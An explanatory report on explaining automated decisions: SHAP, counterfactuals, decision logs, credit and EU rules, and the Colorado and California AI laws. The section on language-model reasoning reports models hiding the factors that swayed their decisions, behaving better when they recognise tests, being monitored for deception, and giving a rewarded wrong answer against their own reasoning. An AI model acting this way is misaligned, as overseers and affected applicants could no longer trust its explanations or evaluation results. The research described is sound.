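Zillow, an American property website, ran a business that bought, renovated and resold homes within months. Its offers depended on forecasts of what each home would sell for. In the third quarter of 2021 it bought 9,680 homes and sold 3,032. On 2 November 2021 it announced that it would close the business and cut about a quarter of its staff. It had written down the value of its homes by $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the following quarter.

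Some causes of Zillow's loss are documented. The company told shareholders that it had bought homes for more than it now expected to sell them for, and that it could not forecast prices accurately enough to keep expanding. Two weeks earlier it had stopped signing new purchases because it lacked the workers to renovate the homes it already had. *The Wall Street Journal* reported that month that managers, worried about losing sellers to rivals, had raised offers above the pricing system's initial figures. That account relies largely on unnamed insiders, but if it is right, part of the loss came from decisions made outside the model.

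Other explanations are conjecture. Drift is plausible because prices had been rising unusually fast and then slowed over the summer, but outsiders can't check this without the home-by-home forecasts. Sellers may also have known things about their homes that Zillow didn't. Suppose Zillow offers its forecast price on 100 homes, and 50 offers are $20,000 too high and 50 are $20,000 too low. If 40 of the owners with high offers accept and only 10 of those with low offers do, Zillow overpays by an average of $12,000 per home it buys, even though its forecasts are right on average. A test on past sales would miss this, because the owners in those sales were not choosing whether to accept Zillow's offers. Some of Zillow's purchases may also have pushed up the local prices that its forecasts then relied on. The market alone is unlikely to explain the loss, since Zillow's rival Opendoor bought even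 more homes that quarter without a write-down of comparable size.

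## Tools that claim to show what drove a recommendation

A trial can show that a model helps without showing why it gave one applicant a 14% risk of default. Most British financial firms that use AI also use some method meant to explain such outputs. An explanation is faithful if it correctly identifies what determined the output, and one that sounds sensible may not be faithful.

There are three main kinds of tool. The first is a model simple enough to read directly. The second, feature attribution, gives each input a numerical share of the credit for the model's output. The third, the counterfactual, describes a small change to the inputs that would flip the decision.

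| Tool | Question it can answer | Question it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Readable model | How does the model turn any set of inputs into an output? | Do the inputs cause the outcome, and is the label right? |
| Feature attribution | How can we divide the gap between this output and the average among the inputs? | What would the output be if an input changed? |
| Counterfactual | Which small change would flip this decision? | How much did each input contribute to the score? |

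Many of the failures below happen when somebody uses one of these tools to answer a question that suits another.

### Scorecards and additive models

A scorecard is a table of points. Lenders usually make one by fitting a logistic regression, then rescaling and rounding its weights. According to Li, logistic regression and decision trees are still widely used in credit scoring. A very small scorecard might look like this:

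| Input | Fewest points | Middle | Most points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | under 1 year: 0 | 1 to 4 years: 10 | 5 years or more: 25 |
| Share of card limits in use | above 75%: 0 | 30% to 75%: 20 | below 30%: 40 |
| Credit applications in the past six months | 3 or more: 0 | 1 or 2: 15 | none: 30 |

Suppose 40 points correspond to odds of six to one that the applicant will repay, and every further 20 points double the odds. An applicant who has held her job for nine years, has used nearly all of her card limits and has applied for credit twice gets 25 + 0 + 15 = 40 points. Her risk of default is one in seven, or 14%. The bank refuses her because it requires a risk below 10%, which means odds of better than nine to one, or 52 points. The bank can therefore explain the refusal exactly, and she can check the sum herself.

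An additive model replaces the bands with curves:

log-odds of default = *β*₀ + *f*₁(*x*₁) + *f*₂(*x*₂) + … + *f*ₙ(*x*ₙ)

Here *β*₀ is a constant, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ are the inputs, and each *f* is a curve that the software learns from the data. An analyst can plot each curve to see what an input adds at any value. Caruana's team found the asthma effect again on such graphs.

A plain additive model can't represent an interaction, such as debt mattering more when income is low. Developers can add a term for a pair of inputs and draw it as a coloured grid, but 30 inputs make 435 possible pairs, which is more grids than anyone will study carefully.

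Even a short scorecard is easy to misread. When inputs overlap, an input with few points may still be closely related to default, because the points are assigned to another input that overlaps with it.

### How Shapley values divide an output

When nobody can read the model, many organisations turn to SHAP, a method that Lundberg and Lee published in 2017. It uses a formula from 1953 by the mathematician Lloyd Shapley, who wanted a fair way to divide the winnings of a game among its players. In SHAP the players are the inputs, and the credit for input *j* is

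*φ*ⱼ = Σ [ |*S*|! (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(*S* ∪ {*j*}) − *v*(*S*) ]

where the sum runs over every set *S* of inputs that leaves out *j*.

Suppose the applicant's details are revealed one at a time. *S* is the set of inputs revealed so far, |*S*| is its size, and *n* is the total number of inputs. *v*(*S*) is the model's expected output when only the inputs in *S* are known, so the second bracket is the change in expected output when *j* is revealed. The first bracket is a weight, equal to the share of all possible orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *j*. The credit for *j* is its average effect over all orders.

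The credits always add up to the difference between this applicant's output and the average output, a property researchers call completeness. With 30 inputs, the formula covers more than a billion sets of inputs for each applicant, so software usually relies on sampling or on shortcuts for particular types of model.

The formula does not specify how to fill in the inputs that are still unknown when calculating *v*(*S*). The marginal version uses values from the whole population, while the conditional version uses only values from people who share the known inputs. *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI* (Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum, 2019) showed that this choice can determine whether an input the model never reads gets any credit.

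A hypothetical model has two inputs, an applicant's income in thousands of dollars and an exact copy of that income. It outputs the first and does not use the second. The mean income is 30 and the applicant earns 40.

| Known inputs | Expected output, marginal | Expected output, conditional |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 30 | 30 |
| Income only | 40 | 40 |
| Copy only | 30 | 40 |
| Both | 40 | 40 |

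The versions differ only when the copy alone is known. The marginal version then draws incomes from everybody, and they average 30. The conditional version draws them only from people whose copy is 40, who all earn 40.

Two inputs can be revealed in two orders, so each order has a weight of ½. In each line below, the first term is for the order in which that line's input comes first.

Marginal version:

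- income: ½ × (40 − 30) + ½ × (40 − 30) = 10
- copy: ½ × (30 − 30) + ½ × (40 − 40) = 0

Conditional version:

- income: ½ × (40 − 30) + ½ × (40 − 40) = 5
- copy: ½ × (40 − 30) + ½ × (40 − 40) = 5

Both versions divide the same gap of 10. In the conditional version, whichever input comes first gets all the credit because its value already reveals the other's, so averaging over the two orders gives each input half.

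Janzing and colleagues think the marginal version is right, because finding out what a program responds to means finding out what happens when its inputs change. *Causal Analysis of Shapley Values* (2024) recommends the marginal version for explaining a model and the conditional one for exploring relationships in the data. *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022) defends both, since the conditional version can reveal hidden dependencies. For instance, if a model uses postcodes but not ethnicity, conditional credit for ethnicity could alert a bank that postcodes are standing in for ethnicity, but it could also wrongly suggest that the model uses ethnicity itself.

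The marginal version has weaknesses too. Calculating it may involve running the model on impossible people, such as someone whose income is 40 in one column and 25 in the copy of that column. This does no harm in this example, but a complex model may give odd outputs for combinations absent from its training data. Zero credit can also mislead someone who wants advice. *Shapley Sets* (2023) considers the case where an input the model doesn't use causes one that it does. If hours worked determine income, working longer would raise the output even though hours get no credit.

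The marginal version is better for finding drivers, but a deployer can't assume that it has that version. Lundberg and Lee's original theory called for conditional values, while their software approximated them with marginal ones. A report labelled "SHAP" should therefore state which version was used and which group of people was used to calculate the average.

### The smallest change that flips the decision

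A counterfactual is the smallest change to an applicant's file that would change the decision. The refused applicant needs 12 more points. She could cut her card use to 75%, which adds 20 points and lowers her risk to 7.7%. She could also wait until her two credit applications are more than six months old, which adds 15 points and lowers her risk to 9%.

Deciding which change is "smallest" means comparing card debt with months of waiting, and there is no neutral scale for that. One common rule is to change as few inputs as possible, but each change above alters only one input, so the rule doesn't settle which one the bank should mention. Kenny, Amoukou and Bewley (2026) also point out in *Beyond Proxy Metrics* that people often can't act on the changes this rule produces, or aren't persuaded to try them.

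A counterfactual is also based on the current model and the applicant's current file, so its advice may no longer hold if either changes. For example, she might pay off her cards with a loan from elsewhere, which adds another credit application to her file, or the bank might retrain the model while she waits.

On a complex model, a counterfactual can reveal less than it seems to. A bank might tell an applicant that earning $5,000 more would get her approved, but an erratic model could still refuse her if she earned $6,000 more. *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2025) proves that a counterfactual reveals nothing about a model's other predictions if the model could be any differentiable function, roughly meaning any smooth one. It becomes informative once there is a known limit on how quickly the model's output can change. A bank that offers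 counterfactuals could therefore test nearby cases and report how far the advice holds.

### Evidence against attributions, and the replies

Adebayo and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity checks for saliency maps*, tested tools that highlight the parts of an image that supposedly mattered to a neural network. They replaced the network's learned weights with random numbers, layer by layer. This destroyed what the network had learned, so the maps should have changed beyond recognition. Some did, but those from a popular method called guided backpropagation still outlined the same objects, much as an edge detector would with no training. In 2021 Yona and Greenfeld objected that the choice of images could explain part of this result, because when a picture contains only one object, the outputs of two very different networks may both depend on it. The test is still a useful minimum, because a tool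 whose maps don't depend on the model's weights can't show what drove an output. A tool that passes may still produce incorrect maps.

Tools that pass may still contradict one another. Krishna and colleagues compared six attribution methods in 2022 and called the contradictions between them the "disagreement problem". *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (Sarpong and Commey, 2026) reports that the median rank correlation between two explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5, where 1 means the same order of inputs and 0 means no relationship. Each method rests on choices, such as what counts as a missing input and what to compare the applicant with, and different choices define importance differently, so the paper doesn't conclude that most of the methods are broken. In the income example, the scores of 10 and 0 and the scores of 5 and 5 are both correct under their own definitions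 of importance. Sarpong and Commey therefore want researchers to report these choices on a ten-item checklist.

This is a good answer for researchers, but it doesn't help a bank that has to name one main reason. A bank with six lists could also pick the one that looks best, so it should choose the method before it sees any results, just as it should fix pass marks before a test.

Retraining a model can also change how a tool ranks its inputs. Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026), in *The Attribution Impossibility*, proved that when inputs are strongly correlated, no ranking of them can at once be faithful to each model, stable when the model is retrained, and free of ties. They found unstable rankings in 68% of 77 public datasets. In their credit example, income and the ratio of debt to income can each rank first in about half of 20 training runs. The attributions may still be correct, because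 the runs may have produced models with different drivers, as different random seeds did in D'Amour's experiments. The rankings also describe importance across all applicants, so they don't show that the main reason for any one refusal varies as much between runs.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of at least 25 models. This cut the rate of reversals to below 1%, and it reports interchangeable inputs as tied. The average is useful for learning what the data support, but it describes the models as a group rather than the single model the bank used to refuse the applicant.

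*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) poses the most serious challenge to these tools. It examines whether a user can infer from an attribution how the output would respond to a change in an input. Its theorem covers methods that are complete, as Shapley values are, and linear, which means that if a model adds up separate effects, each input gets the credit it would get alone. If the model could be any of a rich class of functions, such as neural networks of moderate size, no rule based only on these attributions is guaranteed to predict the response better than guessing.

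If a model has only one input, its average output is 30 and its output for an applicant is 40, that input must get a credit of 10, because completeness requires the credits to add up to the difference. The credit is the same whether a small increase in the input would raise the output, lower it or leave it unchanged. An applicant who reads a positive credit as advice to increase the input could therefore lower her score.

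Bilodeau and colleagues also ran experiments to see how often this happens in practice, since the theorem covers only the worst case. They trained ten neural networks on each of eight datasets, including one on credit approval, and used attributions to predict whether raising an input would raise the output and whether the output was sensitive to that input. Shapley values and a related method, integrated gradients, performed close to guessing in almost every experiment. Simpler methods that use only the model's behaviour near the case sometimes did much better on tabular data, but no method did well on images.

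The theorem doesn't apply to simple models. Günther and colleagues show that Shapley values give no information about other predictions if the model could be any decision tree, but are informative if the tree has a limited depth. This is a rather weak defence of attributions, since people mostly want them for models that are not simple. Günther and colleagues also note that people who supply explanations can manipulate them.

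A better defence of attributions is that they help developers find faults, even if they can't support firm conclusions about one person. Kenny and colleagues describe an earlier study in which 70 healthcare professionals edited training data to improve a model. Those who saw both statistics about the data and an account of the model, including Shapley values, improved it more than those who saw either alone, and those who saw only the account of the model did worst. Attributions seem most useful when checked against other evidence.

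Bilodeau and colleagues recommend changing the model's inputs many times and recording the output each time. In one worked example with ten inputs, about 20,000 runs, which a computer can often complete in minutes, were enough to detect over 90% of models that responded to a small change, with no false alarms.

### Reasons that language models give in words

A language model that screens job applicants or loan files can explain its answer in writing, often as a chain of thought, the text it produces before the answer. *A Removal Based Approach to Improve LLM Faithfulness at Test-Time* (2026) distinguishes two ways these explanations can be unfaithful. An incomplete explanation omits a factor that influenced the answer, and an unsound one cites a factor that didn't.

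Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, looked for factors that affected seven models' hiring, loan and university admission decisions but were missing from the models' stated reasoning. Another language model suggested possible factors and wrote pairs of applications that differed only in one of them. The researchers then counted the pairs that received different decisions and checked whether the reasoning cited the factor.

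In the loan test, adding one sentence about the applicant's religion changed some of Claude Sonnet 4's decisions. Across 2,500 applications, the model approved members of minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often. It cited religion in only 12.4% of the responses where the decision changed. In one pair of responses, it treated the same debt-to-income ratio as a decisive problem in one and as outweighed by good credit in the other. A loan officer who read either response alone would have found it reasonable.

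The effects the study detected are small, and the 95% confidence interval includes zero for about a third of them. Newer models have also replaced the ones it tested. But the debt ratio was in the file and did matter, so nobody could have spotted the omission by reading one response carefully.

Developers who can read a model's chain of thought can see more of what drove its answer, but not everything. Young (2026), in *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, gave 12 reasoning models with public weights exam questions that contained misleading hints, such as a professor's support for a wrong answer. The models followed the hint in 10,506 cases, and in more than half of these the final answer did not acknowledge it. In 11.8% of cases, neither the answer nor the chain of thought acknowledged it. A deployer that buys access to a model and receives only the answer may miss most of what its supplier could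 see.

Such rates depend on how researchers measure faithfulness. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) argues that reasoning that never mentions a hint can still count as faithful by other measures. When a model answered the same question several times, it became much more likely to mention a professor's hint at least once, so some omissions may occur only because the explanation is shortened. Mentions of hints hidden in metadata barely increased. The reason for an omission matters little to a refused applicant, because she gets only one explanation and the factor may be missing from it.

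*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (Mayne, Kang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most favourable evidence. It measured whether a model's explanation of one case helps somebody predict the model's answer to a similar case. The explanations helped for all 18 models tested, removing between 11% and 37% of the prediction errors. They also worked better than explanations written by other models, including stronger ones, which suggests that a model's account of itself contains some information that an outsider can't supply.

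Between 5% and 15% of the explanations were so misleading that every predictor got the next case wrong. In one example, GPT-5.2 had to choose between letting a car kill four men and swerving into four women. It chose not to swerve, citing a principle against taking active measures, but it chose to swerve when the researchers swapped the sexes.

### Examining a model's internals before release

If a model's stated reasons are unreliable, its developer can examine its internal computation. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, published with the model in September 2025, describes an early attempt. Researchers found patterns of internal activity that represented a situation as fake or a test. When they suppressed these patterns and repeated some safety tests, the model misbehaved more often in some of them. It had apparently behaved well partly because it recognised the tests, which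 the researchers could not have learned from the ordinary results.

Mayne and colleagues quote an admission in the same card that "we do not currently have viable dedicated evaluations for reasoning faithfulness". OpenAI's card for GPT-5, from August 2025, relied more heavily on the chain of thought. A monitor that read it flagged deception in 2.1% of the reasoning model's responses, compared with 4.8% for the older o3. The comparison is informative only to the extent that deception leaves traces in the text.

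Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 describes a case in which the model's final answer contradicted its reasoning. A maths problem used in training had a wrong answer, 48, recorded as correct. The model worked out the right answer, 24, and went back and forth, but finally gave 48 because training had rewarded that answer.

These examinations cover broad tendencies, such as deception, in situations that the developer chose. They don't reveal why a bank's system refused a particular applicant, and a bank that rents a closed model can't inspect its internals. It could try if the model's weights were public. *Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that translates the activity in a model's layers into words at each step of its reasoning, then uses a trained classifier to flag where the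 stated reasoning differs from the translation. The translation is itself an explanation, so it needs testing too.

### Good explanations and faithful ones

Netflix checks its explanations thoroughly without checking what drove the recommendations. Its system writes short messages that link a suggested title to something the member has watched, for example by calling both funny holiday romances. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (Kong, Tan and colleagues, 2026) describes language models that judged hundreds of thousands of these messages a week. Netflix had failed messages rewritten up to three times and dropped any that still failed. People rated about 300 more messages each week to check the models' judgements. In a five-week randomised comparison with tens of millions of members, the messages led people to watch more titles that were new to them.

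This is careful quality control, but the judges receive only the message and facts about the two titles, and the system writes messages for each title, not for each member. A message can therefore be accurate, pleasant and useful even if the recommender picked the film because it was popular that week. This hardly matters for a film, but it would for a loan, because a true statement about the applicant's debts does not explain a refusal if the debts made no difference to the decision.

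A tool described as "faithful" may not show what drove a recommendation, because people use the word to mean different things. In *FIRE*, Sani, Meskin and colleagues (2025) rightly complain that systems trained on customer reviews produce fluent text with little connection to the model. Their own system takes the inputs with the largest Shapley values and uses a language model to turn them into a sentence. Yet one of their criteria for faithfulness is whether the sentence's tone matches the predicted rating. Li uses "faithful" to mean close to the true patterns in the data, which a model may not have learned. A buyer should ask which inputs the supplier changed to test the explanations, and how the model's output changed.

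### A test that any deployer can run

Mayne and colleagues' method works for attributions, counterfactuals and written reasons, because it requires only permission to submit altered cases. A bank could adapt it.

1. Draw 200 past applications at random and collect the model's decision and explanation for each.
2. Pair each with a real application that differs in one or two inputs. Real cases avoid impossible combinations. Include enough pairs in which the decision may change.
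3. Ask people who don't know the model to predict its decision on the second application, first without the explanation and then with it.
4. Run the model on the second application and count the correct predictions.

Suppose people predict 140 of the 200 decisions correctly without the explanations and 155 with them. The accuracies are 70% and 77.5%, and the share of errors that the explanations removed is

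(0.775 − 0.70) / (1 − 0.70) = 0.25.

A value of 1 would mean that the explanations made every prediction correct, and a negative value that they spoiled more predictions than they corrected. To see whether 0.25 could be due to chance, the bank can count the predictions that changed. If the explanations corrected 25 and spoiled 10, the net gain is 15. If each of the 35 changes had been equally likely to go either way, the standard deviation of the net gain would be √35, or about 6, so a gain of 15 is unlikely to be due to chance.

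An average can hide a particular fault, so the bank should also change single inputs on purpose.

| What the explanation contains | Change to the input | Prediction | If the prediction fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| High card use as the main reason for refusal | lower card use | the risk falls | the explanation may be unsound |
| No mention of the applicant's postcode | swap the postcode | the risk stays the same | the explanation is incomplete |

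Anyone who read the conditional credits in the income example as drivers would fail this check, because they would expect changing the copy alone to change the output, and it would not. For a counterfactual, the bank should try the stated change and a slightly larger one. A language model can give different answers to the same file, so the bank should run each version several times before attributing a difference to the input.

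The bank should set the pass mark in advance and read every case in which the explanation misled all the predictors. If most of those cases involve the same input, such as occupation, the explanations are probably wrong about how the model uses it. The bank also needs to repeat the test whenever it retrains the model, because retraining may change what drives the recommendations.

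## Records of decision factors and reasons for those affected

Even if a bank has tested its explanations, it can't answer a refused applicant who complains six months later unless it kept a record of her case. Organisations keep three kinds of record for this purpose, each with different readers.

The first record describes the model. An inventory lists every model the organisation uses, and the entry for a loan model might give its purpose (approving unsecured personal loans), its label (three missed payments in a row within two years), its training data, its latest test results, its known limits and the manager who owns it. Fuller documentation supports each entry. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell et al., 2019) proposed a short standard form for such information, the model card, which many developers now publish. The second record is a log of every decision. The third is the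 letter or message giving the affected person the reasons.

If the developer of the American health-cost model had documented that the model's label was next year's medical spending, a hospital could have noticed the gap between spending and illness. A log entry for one patient would not have revealed that gap, and documentation can't explain why a particular patient missed out.

### A log entry for one refused loan

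Suppose a bank uses a model made of several hundred decision trees, and a loan officer reviews its recommendations. The entry for a refused applicant could look like this.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Case | application 48213, 9 November 2026, 10:42 |
| Model and threshold | default model, version 4.2; refuse at a risk of 10% or more |
| Inputs as seen | 92% of card limits in use; 2 credit applications in six months; debt payments at 38% of income; 9 years in current job; 26 other inputs, stored with their sources |
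| Output and confidence | 14% risk of default; 20 retrained versions gave 11% to 17% |
| Main factors | card use +5.1 percentage points, credit applications +1.9, debt payments +0.8, time in job −1.4, all others −0.4 |
| How the bank derived them | marginal Shapley values, compared with the average risk of 8% among 1,000 randomly chosen applicants |
| Check on the first factor | with card use at 70% and related inputs adjusted, the risk is 8.8% |
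| What else the reviewer consulted | credit file and two payslips; no call to the applicant |
| Final decision | refused at 11:05 by officer 17 |
| Override | none |
| Reasons sent | share of card limits in use; number of recent credit applications |

An investigator with this entry and a working copy of version 4.2 can run the stored inputs again and should get 14%. The investigator can also check whether the bank applied the right threshold and whether the letter matches the factors. If the applicant proves that she had paid off her cards a week earlier, the investigator can correct the balance, run the model again and find out whether the old figure led to the refusal.

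The entry shows that the officer reported consulting two payslips, but not how carefully he read them or whether they could have changed his mind. It also can't show whether the applicant would have repaid. The range of 11% to 17% comes from retraining the same kind of model, so an equally accurate model of another kind might still have approved her. The main factors depend on the method and the comparison group, so the entry names both. A single entry can't reveal discrimination, because an investigator would have to compare thousands of similar applicants.

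If the officer had approved the loan against the recommendation, the log would need a reason that somebody else could check, such as "cards paid off on 2 November, statement seen". An investigator would learn almost nothing from "good customer", and it would be useless to anyone studying overrides to find out which inputs the model handles badly.

Rerunning a case also requires the old version of the model. A bank that buys a model should therefore have its supplier keep retired versions, or store a copy with a third party. A rented language model may give a different answer when rerun, and its supplier may withdraw it within a year or two, so the log should contain the full instructions and the full response.

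American credit rules generally require lenders to keep records of consumer applications for 25 months after telling the applicant the result. Once the European Union's high-risk rules apply, deployers will have to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period. An applicant who learns of a possible fault after a year could find that the log has been deleted.

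### From a score to the reasons in a refusal letter

American lenders have had to explain refusals since the 1970s. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and its implementing rule, Regulation B, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to send a refused applicant the specific principal reasons or tell her that she may ask for them. A letter that mentions only a low score or the bank's internal standards is not enough. The official commentary on Regulation B adds that giving more than four reasons is unlikely to help the applicant. The reasons must relate to factors the system scored, and the lender may not omit a principal reason because it looks odd to the applicant.

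Under the commentary, a lender can find these reasons by comparing the applicant's points for each factor with the average for applicants who only just passed, or with the average for all applicants. The factors with the largest shortfalls become the reasons. The lender can also use any other method that gives substantially similar results.

On the three-part scorecard described earlier, a different applicant gets 35 points and needs 52. She has been in her job for less than a year, uses half of her card limits and has applied for credit twice.

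| Factor | Her points | Average of those who just passed | Shortfall | Average of all applicants | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time in current job | 0 | 17 | 17 | 10 | 10 |
| Share of card limits in use | 20 | 20 | 0 | 25 | 5 |
| Recent credit applications | 15 | 19 | 4 | 27 | 12 |

The main reason is her short time in the job under the first comparison and her recent applications under the second. The calculations are correct and both methods are acceptable. If the bank sends two reasons, she will see both, but if it sends only one, the reason she sees depends on the choice of comparison, which she knows nothing about.

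For a model that nobody can read, lenders often replace the points with feature attributions, but a list of the largest ones can mislead in several ways, including when inputs overlap. Suppose the share of card limits in use adds 2.0 percentage points to an applicant's risk, her total card balance adds 1.8, the number of months in which she used most of her limits adds 1.6, and recent credit applications add 2.5. The applications come first if each input is ranked separately, although card debt as a whole added 5.4 percentage points, more than twice as much. The lender should group related inputs before ranking them.

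A letter based on conditional Shapley values could also name an input the model doesn't use, which would breach the requirement to give only scored factors. An attribution list covers only the score, so if the applicant passed the model's threshold but the officer refused her because her payslips didn't match her stated income, the letter has to give the officer's reason.

Some lenders confuse their reasons for refusing a loan with the key factors that lowered the applicant's credit score. The Fair Credit Reporting Act requires lenders to disclose the score and those factors when a score from an outside agency contributes to a refusal. Listing the factors doesn't satisfy Regulation B, because they explain the agency's score and the lender may have refused the loan for another reason.

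In *Machine Learning Explainability & Fairness* (2022), the research organisation FinRegLab and academics at Stanford tested whether explanation tools could support letters telling applicants why they were refused credit. Some tools reliably identified inputs connected to an applicant's refusal, but results varied between tools and none was best at every task. A lender therefore needs to test its chosen tool on its own model.

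The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the federal agency responsible for Regulation B, issued two circulars on complex models. In 2022 it said that a lender could not excuse vague reasons by saying its model was too complex to understand. In 2023 it said that lenders could not tick the nearest reason on the bureau's sample form if it did not reflect the real one. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so a lender whose procedures cite a circular should check its current status. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the statute, Regulation B and the official commentary, and does not depend on the circulars, which only interpret the law.

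### A €10 phone contract and the European right to an explanation

A similar question arose in European data protection law. A mobile phone company in Austria refused a woman a contract that would have cost €10 a month, because an automated credit check found that she couldn't afford it. She asked Dun & Bradstreet Austria, which ran the check, how it had assessed her. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people subject to certain automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union explained what that phrase means in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22) on 27 February 2025.

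The Court held that the company must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied to the person's data to reach a particular result, such as a credit profile. The explanation must be concise and intelligible, so a complex formula or a detailed description of every step would not be enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far changes in their personal data would have changed the result.

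That suggestion describes a counterfactual. The bank in the log example could tell the applicant that if she had been using 70% of her card limits instead of 92%, her risk would have been 8.8%, below the threshold. The Court did not prescribe a method, but to meet the requirement to explain what it "actually applied", a company would need to test its statements on the model.

The companies involved objected that a good explanation gives away trade secrets. The Court answered that a company which believes this must give the disputed information to the data-protection authority or the court, which then weighs the interests on each side and decides how much the person may see. National law may not automatically bar access whenever a trade secret is at stake. An official might therefore read the whole scoring formula while the applicant receives only the part that explains her result.

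The right applies to decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. The Court had already held in *SCHUFA* (2023) that producing a credit score can count as such a decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. This prevents the score's producer and the lender from each referring the applicant to the other. But an applicant still has to ask for the information, and may not know that a score exists.

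Article 86 of the AI Act is broader in one respect, because it applies even when a person reviewed the recommendation. It covers most of the sensitive uses listed in Annex III. Someone who believes a decision in one of these areas harmed their health, safety or fundamental rights can ask the deployer for a clear and meaningful explanation of the system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank would therefore need to explain its threshold and what the officer did, as well as the score.

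The article applies only where other EU law does not already provide the right. It relies on the definition of a high-risk system in the chapter whose dates the July 2026 amendment moved, but it is not part of that chapter. Applicants will probably find the article hard to use before the main rules for Annex III apply on 2 December 2027.

### What Colorado replaced

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first comprehensive state AI law in the United States, then replaced it two years later, before it took effect. The old law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. As the law firm Davis Polk explains, the replacement dropped that duty, along with mandatory risk-management programmes and impact assessments. It also dropped a requirement to tell people the principal reasons for an adverse decision.

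Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, signed on 14 May 2026, applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. The law covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences a decision about education, employment, housing, lending, insurance, health care or essential government services. An output materially influences a decision if it is more than a trivial factor and affects the outcome, for example by ranking or scoring people.

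The law has large exceptions. Most hospitals and health insurers that follow federal health-privacy law are exempt from the main duties, except when they make employment decisions, so a sepsis alert would normally fall outside the law. Many fraud-prevention systems would too. The employment category covers only work that creates or may create an employer-employee relationship, which could exclude platforms whose drivers are genuinely self-employed.

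A deployer must tell people beforehand that it uses such a system, and a prominent public notice is enough. If the decision goes against someone, the deployer must send them a plain description of the decision and the system's role in it within 30 days. It must also explain how to correct personal data, request human review and get more information, including the system's name, version and developer, and the types and sources of personal data it used.

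A description of the system's role is less than American credit law already requires, since it need not identify the factors that counted against the person. A recruiter could tell a rejected candidate that software scored every application and that the employer interviewed the highest scorers, without explaining why her score was low. The person who reviews her case must have enough information to understand the principal factors behind the output, but the statute does not expressly give the candidate the same information.

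Lenders can use the federal refusal letter to satisfy the Colorado law too, if the letter contains everything that law requires. A letter that gives two good reasons but doesn't mention the model would probably need an extra sentence saying that a model was used.

Developers must give deployers instructions for monitoring the system and a description of its intended uses, known limits and categories of training data. Both must keep records for three years. The Colorado General Assembly listed version numbers and change logs as examples of what deployers may keep, but did not expressly require them to record the inputs and factors for each decision. A deployer could meet the record-keeping duty with much less than the log entry above, and an investigator might then be unable to rerun the case.

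Colorado also treats trade secrets differently from the European Court. A deployer may withhold a trade secret if it tells the person it has done so. No authority has to review the information first, so a person who objects must persuade the attorney general to look into it. Only the attorney general can enforce the law, and until 2030 he must normally give a company 60 days to fix a violation that can be fixed.

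### The rules and the court order

Colorado's attorney general, Phil Weiser, published draft rules in August 2026 and a revised draft in October. He adopted the final rules on 19 November, according to *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026). Under the final rules, a score or ranking that an employer reviews before or during a hiring decision is "presumed to Materially Influence" the decision, but the employer can produce evidence to the contrary.

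A court order complicates enforcement. Elon Musk's xAI sued on 9 April to block the 2024 law, and the US Justice Department joined the case. Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk's xAI Seeks Injunction* (2026) reported that on 27 April a federal magistrate judge protected companies from penalties for violations that occur up to 14 days after the court rules on xAI's forthcoming request for an injunction. In the motion that led to the order, Weiser said he did not intend to enforce the 2024 law or any replacement until the rulemaking had ended, according to Proskauer's *Major Developments Put Colorado's AI Law on Ice Ahead of Implementation*.

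That undertaking ended when he adopted the rules. The order is harder to interpret, because xAI was challenging a law that the legislature has since repealed and replaced. A deployer that relies on the order to ignore the January date takes a risk.

### California's notice and access duties

California's rules on automated decisions also take effect on 1 January 2027. In *A view from DC* (2026), Zweifel-Keegan compares them with Colorado's.

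| | Colorado | California |
|---|---|---|
| Who has to comply | companies and non-profits of any size | businesses with annual revenue above about $28 million, or that handle data on at least 100,000 consumers or households, or that earn over half their revenue from selling or sharing data |
| Which systems | those that materially influence a covered decision | those that replace or substantially replace human decision-making |
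| Notice beforehand | that the deployer uses a system, and how to learn more | also the categories of data that affect the output, how the business uses the output, and the person's rights |
| Information afterwards | sent within 30 days of an adverse outcome | on request: the system's purpose, how it processed the person's data, its output, and how the business used it |

California's rules entitle people to more information about what drove the output than Colorado's law does, but only where human involvement is slight. Colorado's law covers many more systems. The applicant in the log example would probably get the Colorado disclosure. In California she would probably get neither the notice nor the right of access, because an officer with authority to decide looked at other evidence, and because California's privacy law exempts much of the data that banks handle under federal financial-privacy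 law.

### Objections to the Colorado rules

Businesses objected first to the timetable. AFSA (2026), an association of consumer lenders, asked in September for nine to twelve months without enforcement after the final rules. The US Chamber of Commerce asked for at least twelve months before the duties began. Weiser's office offered to concentrate at first on "egregious and intentional violations". Crenshaw (2026) replied for the Chamber, in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, that such a promise does not bind the office later. Small deployers have a fair complaint, because there are about six weeks between adoption and the start date. Business groups also warned of conflicts with existing laws, according to Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window*.

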